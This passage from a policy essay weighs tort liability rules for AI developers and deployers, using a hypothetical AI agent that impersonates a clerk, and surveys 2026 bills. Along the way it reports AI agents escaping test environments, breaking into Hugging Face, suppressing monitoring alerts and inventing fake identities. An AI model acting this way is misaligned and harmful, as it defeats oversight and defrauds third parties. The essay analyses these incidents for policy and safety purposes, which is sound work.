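Negligence works in Shavell's model because the court knows the best level of care, which a real court would have to estimate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives part of the cost of containment. It puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the monitored inference compute, the computing power used to run a model. At that rate, the $2 million in the example would pay for monitoring $10 million of inference compute, though OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially between workloads.

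The benefit is much harder to estimate. A jury would need to know how many impersonations the monitoring would have prevented, and the laboratory might be the only party with data on this. A trial over an email sent in 2026 might also not take place until 2029. By then the danger might seem obvious and better containment might be cheap, but jurors would have to ignore what everyone had learned since the email was sent.

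If the court sets the standard of care too low, the laboratory will spend too little on containment. Suppose the court decides that a basic email filter is enough, and the filter costs $0.1 million and prevents only five of the 40 impersonations. The laboratory can install the filter, skip the $2 million system and owe nothing. If laboratories don't know what standard the court will set, some will spend more than they should to be safe, and others will spend too little and risk liability.

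Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only that the AI agent caused the harm and how much harm there was. The laboratory decides what containment is worth buying, and it usually knows more about that than a judge. But strict liability doesn't make the laboratory easier to find or better able to pay.

The software firm may also be better placed than the laboratory to contain the agent. If the firm could prevent 35 of the 40 impersonations by spending $0.2 million to lock sender names, it should do so rather than have the laboratory spend $2 million to prevent 30. Economists call the software firm the least-cost avoider. Making the laboratory liable could still get sender names locked if the laboratory refused to supply deployers that left them unlocked, or charged those deployers more. Making both companies liable gives each a reason to wait for the other to act, unless their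 contract settles who does the work.

### Less logging, less testing and less disclosure

Liability can also encourage a laboratory to hide harm instead of preventing it. Suppose victims can trace one case in five because the laboratory keeps detailed logs, but could trace only one in 20 if it deleted them every week. Without containment, deleting the logs would reduce its expected damages from $0.8 million to $0.2 million. The $2 million containment system would reduce damages by the same amount, but deleting logs costs almost nothing. Multiplying damages by five would strengthen the incentive to delete them, because deletion would then save the laboratory $3 million.

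One reply is that laboratories need their logs. The Next Web reported that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find the four models that had reached the open internet in its tests. Without those transcripts, it couldn't have studied what had gone wrong. But a company could still decide early on to keep very few logs, so the reply would be stronger if courts adopted Yao's presumption about missing logs.

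Testing creates a similar problem under negligence, because a bad result makes the next impersonation foreseeable. The laboratory's lawyers might therefore prefer that it not test, but a court could find that careless if the model handles other people's money. Under strict liability, ignorance is no defence, so testing adds little legal risk and may help the laboratory avoid paying damages later.

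Some tests are themselves dangerous, and liability for them could lead laboratories and outside evaluators to run fewer tests or less realistic ones. AISI discovered its AI agent's fake identities because it had tested models under permissive conditions. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the summer's incidents and resumed them under stricter rules. If small evaluators couldn't afford to meet such rules, the laboratory might learn about some dangerous behaviour only after release. A laboratory that also had to pay for harm after release would have a reason to keep testing, but it might prefer to test privately.

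The evidence on disclosure is mixed. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own publications, as Boone describes. These include an October 2026 report that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and research published about a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at another laboratory might conclude that publishing nothing is safer.

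But the complaint also attacks OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so saying nothing has legal risks too. Laboratories have disclosed a great deal while facing lawsuits. Anthropic told organisations about intrusions they hadn't noticed, which gave those organisations grounds to sue. Anthropic reported that it also gave METR access to transcripts and let Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. AISI said it had disclosed its own incident so that others could learn from it, although a government body has less to fear from a lawsuit than a company does.

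These examples can't show how common silence is, because nobody can count the incidents laboratories have kept secret. A legal duty to report would give them less discretion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, already requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the laboratory wouldn't have to report the Ortiz email.

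Lawsuits can also reveal information. In the mid-1980s, American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims to learn how patients were harmed, and used the results to improve safety. Researchers could do something similar for AI agents if insurers collected enough claims and shared them.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now wanted its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of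 detecting something concerning, and expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI said its higher security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported in September that AI agents had again got out of what should have been a secure environment, despite OpenAI's first changes. OpenAI then moved the training and testing of its frontier models into offline environments, which it described in October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It had also set its strongest models to attack these defences, and they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. By November OpenAI could stop a research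 job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Anthropic conceded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep those models off the internet by default, to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company stopped using live web access in its internal evaluations in October.

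AISI made similar changes. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an AI agent's actions during a test. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

These changes came before any court had ruled on the incidents. Lotz reported that the earliest known lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in dates from 29 September. By early December, neither that case nor California's had produced a ruling on liability.

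| Date in 2026 | Containment | Legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic begins a company-wide security effort | |
| 1 June | | Florida sues OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| July and August | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI pause or restrict tests | State attorneys general demand answers from OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | A non-profit sues OpenAI over the break-in |
| October | OpenAI describes offline training, and Anthropic cuts live web access from internal tests | |
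| November | OpenAI describes its 35-second stop | California sues OpenAI over the break-in |

This order shows that no judgment forced the laboratories to act, though they may still have feared one. OpenAI's lawyers would have realised in July that someone might sue. The company already faced Florida's lawsuit of 1 June, which included claims for negligence and strict liability and sought up to $10,000 for each violation of a consumer law (PPC Land, 2026).

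Several other things could explain the changes equally well. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI has committed to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has suitable safeguards. The commitment is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires frontier laboratories to have such a policy (Fortune, 2026). On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company also had its reputation and its own computers to protect.

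Some of the spending came before the incidents. Anthropic began its security effort in early April because its Mythos model was an attractive target for attackers and its own use of AI agents had grown quickly. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had met their goals by early summer. Anyone who compared the company's January and August spending might wrongly attribute the whole increase to the July incidents or the lawsuits that followed.

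AISI is a useful comparison because it is less likely to have to pay damages than a private company. It still made many of the same changes, so embarrassment and a wish to prevent harm were probably enough to produce at least some of them. A single government institute's response doesn't show how much a laboratory would have spent without the threat of liability. Measuring that would require similar laboratories under different liability rules, but the few large ones all sell their models across the US and were reacting to the same events.

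Most of these changes also concern laboratories' own training and tests. Keeping a model offline during training does not stop a debt-collection product from emailing a clerk a year later. To prevent that, the laboratory and the deployer would have to spend money on containing the finished product, which may make it slower or less useful to paying customers.

### What other industries show

Workers' compensation provides some of the best evidence that making companies pay can save lives. US employers pay for most injuries at work regardless of fault, and larger employers with more injuries usually pay higher insurance premiums. Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be more than 20% higher without the system. But injured workers know who their employer is and can usually claim without suing, advantages that someone impersonated by an AI agent may not have.

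Research on car accidents is less clear. Some US states replaced part of drivers' liability with no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurers. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found in 2001 that these laws were associated with more road deaths, but David Loughran of the research organisation RAND found no clear effect that same year. Unlike laboratories, drivers can also die in the accidents they cause, so they have a reason to be careful even without liability.

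Members of the US armed forces on active duty can't sue over bad treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared the two groups and found that hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to those patients. At least in these hospitals, the extra spending that liability caused doesn't seem to have made patients safer. Liability could lead laboratories to buy similarly wasteful containment, such as approval screens that users click through without reading.

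The best-known dispute is about product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that companies already have strong reasons to make products safe, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators often set safety standards. They looked at studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines and found little sign that lawsuits had made these products safer. They add that getting a dollar to a victim takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products.

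Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence fell far short of justifying this conclusion. A few studies that fail to find an effect don't prove there is none, and markets and regulators miss many dangers. They also objected to judging the law only by how well it prevents accidents and compensates people. In their view, the law gives people a way to hold a company accountable for wronging them, which would matter to Ortiz even if her lawsuit didn't change any laboratory's budget. Polinsky and Shavell answered the criticism but remained sceptical.

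A 2012 review published by the Cato Institute also questions whether product liability produces the right amount of safety. It warns that courts may treat a new kind of risk more harshly than a familiar one, which can discourage companies from introducing products that are safer overall. A laboratory might similarly worry that if a new containment method fails in an unexpected way, a jury may ask why the laboratory didn't do what everyone else did.

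Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for AI impersonation than for most products. Car buyers can avoid a model that kills its drivers, but Ortiz never bought anything from the laboratory, and Brook made money when the AI agent used her name. Few regulations directly address AI impersonation. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where market forces and regulation are weak.

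Their figure for legal costs is harder to dismiss. In the example where every case is traced, the laboratory under strict liability spends $2 million on containment and pays $1 million to the remaining victims. If delivering that $1 million costs another $1 million in legal expenses, the total is $4 million, the same as the impersonations would have cost with no containment and no lawsuits. A negligence rule would avoid most of the legal expenses if everyone agreed that the laboratory had been careful, because the remaining victims would have no reason to sue. If they disagreed, each case could cost more than under strict liability, because both sides would need experts on what containment was reasonable.

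## Should developers be liable without fault?

Under current US law, Dana Ortiz would probably recover nothing from the laboratory whose model wrote the email in her name. Some scholars and legislators want developers to pay for such harm even if they were not careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and negligence a core dispute.

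### Abnormally dangerous activities

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued for strict liability in a 2024 article on catastrophic risk. Weil considers training and releasing the most advanced AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, because even their developers can't reliably predict or control what the models will do. Negligence law gives developers little reason to deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. A developer that has to pay for harm even when it isn't at fault has a reason to look for new precautions, or to delay a release until it finds them.

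The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has turned a similar idea into a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It would not make deployers or users liable. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and training.

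One objection is that care often does work. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to make a manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that negligence law was good enough because carelessness had caused the leak, not a property of the chemical that care couldn't control. The Ortiz email looks much the same, because the software firm could have prevented it by locking the sender's name. Weil could reply that a model that tends to deceive people may do so in another way, and that nobody knows how to train this tendency out completely. That is a good argument about models in general, but it doesn't show that care would have failed in Ortiz's case.

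Ortiz would also struggle to meet the legal test. The American Law Institute's current version requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and impersonation mostly threatens money and reputations. The activity must also be uncommon, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, writes that banks, retailers and airlines are using AI agents in more and more of their operations. A legislature could drop both requirements, but the Future of Life Institute's bill would not help Ortiz, because a $50,000 fraud is not the kind of catastrophe it covers.

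### Extra damages for near misses

Weil's other main proposal deals with disasters so large that no company or insurer could pay for them, which lawsuits therefore do little to deter. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases that showed a risk of such a disaster, even if no human had been malicious or reckless.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a probability q of an uninsurable disaster costing H, and a probability p of a smaller harm that leads to a successful lawsuit. To make the developer take account of the disaster, punitive damages in the smaller case should be about qH/p. If q is one in 10,000 and H is $100 billion, the expected loss from a disaster is $10 million. If p is 20%, the punitive award should be $50 million, because a 20% chance of paying $50 million costs $10 million on average.

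A jury would have to estimate q, and experts disagree enormously about it. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the right award would be $5 million. The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are another obstacle when the smaller harm is only, say, $1 million. Weil's defenders can point to *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that defendant had acted in bad faith, which Weil's proposal doesn't require.

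Most impersonation doesn't fit this proposal. Losses like Ortiz's are fairly small and could happen often, and insurers normally handle such risks well. Insurers may worry more about one faulty model deceiving thousands of people at once, but even those losses would usually not be too large for anyone to pay. For her case to fit, Ortiz would need evidence that the fault behind her email could have caused something far worse.

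The AI agent in AISI's test, which invented people to get malicious code approved, is closer to what Weil has in mind, because such code could spread to many computers. But his proposal works only for near misses that do some harm, and nobody in the test seems to have lost anything, so nobody could have sued for the extra damages.

### Treating the AI agent as an employee

Strict liability for dangerous activities is a poor fit for Ortiz's case, but vicarious liability would suit it well. Anat Lior argued in 2020 that the law should treat AI systems like legal agents and hold the people behind them liable as principals. Courts can't easily adopt this rule, because software can't commit a tort. A statute could solve that by making a business liable for its AI agent's conduct whenever it would be liable for the same conduct by an employee.

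Under such a statute, Brook would be liable to the customer for fraud and to Ortiz for appropriation of identity, and neither the customer nor Ortiz would have to identify a precaution that Brook failed to take. The statute would also close the enterprise responsibility gap that Mukherjee and Chang describe.

The main difficulty is deciding who the employer is. Mihailis Diamantis, who proposed a similar "labor model" in 2023, would look at which company controls the software and benefits from its work. Brook received the $40,000, but the software firm controlled the sender settings and the laboratory trained the model. One argument for holding the deployer liable is that it decides what the AI agent may do and can see how customers use it. The arguments for holding the developer liable include that a deployer can't retrain a model that lies, and that many deployers are too small to pay.

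The law could make more than one company liable. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for the same worker's negligence because both were entitled to control his work. They split the loss equally.

The European Parliament made a similar proposal for AI in 2020, with strict liability for whoever ran a high-risk system and whoever supplied its technology and continuing support. The rule would have covered serious non-physical harm that led to a provable financial loss, up to €1 million. Ortiz's $10,000 might have qualified, although debt collection might not have been on the list of high-risk systems. The European Commission instead proposed the fault-based AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

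Holding private users liable for their AI agents, as employers are for their employees, could be harsh. If Matt Robb's agent had lied to the buyer of his keyboard, Robb could have been liable for fraud although he had only wanted help with a CA$15 sale. A legislature could avoid this by applying the rule only to businesses, so that Meta would have to pay instead.

### The case for keeping fault

Herbosch thinks AI needs targeted changes to tort law rather than a new system. He argues that many scholars exaggerate how different AI is from other products, and that AI's special problems arise mainly when an AI system is unusually complex or when much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it.

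Suppose a small company sells an AI tool that warns people about scams. It earns $1 million a year, saves the public another $10 million, and causes $2 million of harm despite proper care. The tool is worth having, but under strict liability the company would lose $1 million a year and might withdraw it. Under negligence, the company would stay in business, and the people harmed by the tool would bear the $2 million.

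This is a good argument for protecting some useful systems, but not a debt-collection product. Most of that product's benefit goes to Brook, which can pay a higher price if the software firm has to cover the harm. Even for the scam detector, the government could compensate the victims or subsidise the tool, so that the victims would not have to bear losses for everyone else's benefit.

Critics also worry that strict liability would favour large companies, which can survive a bad year and afford lawyers. The Future of Life Institute replies that small firms already carry too much of the risk because the big laboratories' contracts shift it to them. Its second model bill, based on product liability, would void those contract terms (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The bill would treat the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably.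 Deployers could still be jointly liable with the developer, so the bill would reduce their risk without removing it.

In Senate testimony on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law as flexible enough to "apply time-tested liability principles in new and complex situations", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. These positions are compatible because courts can adapt the law, but a legislature can act faster. A negligence rule would still leave Ortiz without a remedy if all three companies were careful, even though she never chose to deal with any of them.

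### Safe harbours

Some legislators would protect companies from liability if they meet an approved standard. This safe harbour could make containment spending more predictable, because a laboratory would know in advance what it had to buy.

The standard may demand too little. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares several ways of handling harm by AI agents and suggests studying how to combine them. In announcing the work, the group said that current safe harbour proposals could fail to provide meaningful governance in return.

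The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would protect qualifying developers from claims over errors when a "learned professional", such as a lawyer or doctor, uses their AI product at work. Suppose a law firm had used the debt-collection AI agent. The bill makes exceptions for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, but these might not apply because nobody at the laboratory knew about the email. If they didn't, the law firm would be the only realistic defendant for someone like Ortiz to sue.

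Under a milder version, compliance with the standard would create a presumption of reasonable care, which Ortiz could rebut with evidence such as an ignored test result. The laboratory would have less certainty, but a company could not rely on a standard it knew to be out of date.

### Compulsory insurance and AI agents with their own money

Because some companies could not pay the damages they owe, Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured self-driving car injures someone, the insurer pays the victim first and then claims the money back from whoever was responsible. A similar rule for AI agents would suit Ortiz even better than Weil's requirement. Brook's insurer would pay Ortiz and then argue with the software firm and the laboratory about who was at fault.

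Insurers have recently been excluding generative AI from ordinary business policies. An insurance requirement would amount to a ban if nobody sold the coverage. A legislature could start with a low minimum for coverage, since most impersonation losses are modest, and have the government cover the largest losses. A 1957 US law on nuclear power is a partial precedent, since it requires operators to carry insurance and caps what they owe after an accident.

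Another proposal would give the AI agent itself limited legal personality and some assets, so that victims would have a single defendant and wouldn't need to trace the companies behind it. Herbosch cites a 2021 article by Alicia Lai that proposes a form of corporate personhood for AI. But if the AI agent held only $20,000 and the claims totaled $50,000, Ortiz would receive $4,000 and the customer $16,000, while the companies kept any other profits. The law could make the companies pay the rest, but then the AI agent's legal personality would add little to what insurance already provides.

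### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argued in 2025 that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when a user tells them to. Their proposal focuses on how AI agents should behave rather than who should pay for harm. The law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and governments could require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it in sensitive work.

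This could prevent impersonations like the Ortiz email, which would help people who would never discover one or could not afford to sue. If an AI agent had a legal duty not to defraud people, its email could also count as the wrongful act that vicarious liability now lacks, and a further rule could make Brook pay for it.

Critics can object that the law is often unclear and differs from place to place. Debt-collection rules vary between US states, for example, and an AI agent that stopped at every doubtful point would be of little use. This matters less for impersonation, because forging a stranger's approval to obtain money is not a borderline case. A more serious problem is that a duty on software doesn't compensate anyone, so O'Keefe and his co-authors' proposal would also need one of the liability rules above.

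### The White House's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why in September, when he told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, takes a similar view. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, according to Eastland.

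Bessent's remark describes strict liability better than current law, under which Ortiz would probably lose a suit against the company that created the model. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning to Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an AI agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models or whether users share the responsibility. If the White House wants lawsuits to keep AI safe, it may need new legislation so that they can succeed.

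The Trump administration's other measures give victims little basis to sue. On 29 September, AI executives signed a safety commitment that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. According to the bill's findings, it sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech". That could help Ortiz when the laboratory argues that her complaint is about the model's words.

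Under a proposed federal bill, developers could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would also make some defects easier to prove, because a court could infer a defect if the incident "was of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of a defect" and wasn't due solely to other causes. Ortiz could argue that a properly working debt-collection agent doesn't forge approvals, and so avoid having to propose a better way to train the model.

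The software firm would probably count as a developer too, because it built the debt collector. Brook would be the deployer. According to a summary from the US Senate Judiciary Committee, a deployer is liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and Brook did neither. Ortiz could still use her state-law claims against Brook, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

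The bill as introduced appears to count financial and reputational injury as harm, which would remove Ortiz's biggest obstacle to a claim against the laboratory. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section guide, it would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the incident happened earlier. If the laboratory were foreign, it would have to appoint someone in the US to receive legal papers.

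### The bills of autumn 2026

Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after the summer's hacking incidents. The Chinese-language article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill as an amendment to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause harm by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of it.

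The bill therefore still requires fault for liability, although it provides for both civil and criminal penalties. It would not cover the Ortiz email unless the AI agent had broken into an account to send it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the senators "announced" the bill on 1 October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had introduced it.

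Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on 7 October with a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). According to Stanciuc, it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Ortiz is a third party, so this draft comes closest to giving her a claim against the laboratory without proof of fault, but she could win only if the final version covered purely financial loss.

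Another proposal, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. They could then owe Ortiz the duty of care that South Carolina's courts denied the identity theft victim in *Huggins*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would displace some state AI rules but let states pass more protective ones.

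Trahan had earlier drafted the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes it as focused on model safety and the workforce, with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Ortiz's appropriation claim against Brook should survive because Brook only used an AI agent. The laboratory might argue that the block would stop her from using California's AB 316 against it, because AB 316 applies to companies that developed AI.

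In September, senators were also discussing a duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof of reasonable safety measures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block unsafe models and that the law would override state AI laws. A duty that only the government enforces wouldn't compensate Ortiz, and email fraud is far less severe than the catastrophes the senators had in mind.

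| Proposal | Who might have to pay Ortiz under it? | Would it displace state law? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The laboratory or the software firm, if their product was defective | Only where the two conflict | Introduced in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Nobody; it protects developers when professionals use their products | Yes, for many claims against those developers | Introduced in 2025 |
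| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody, unless the AI agent hacked into something | Unclear | Announced in October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | The developer, even if it was careful | Unclear | Discussion draft |
| Trump America AI Act | A developer or deployer that failed to prevent foreseeable harm | Partly | Discussion draft |
| Great American AI Act | Probably nobody new | Yes, for laws on AI development, for three years | Discussion draft |
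| Senate duty-of-care talks | Probably nobody | Yes, for state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, when every bill that hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, and those who have only published drafts can still introduce them.

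The new majority should help Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It may also help Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, but her plan deals with "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Hawley will lose the chair of his subcommittee, and the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring. Any bill will still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
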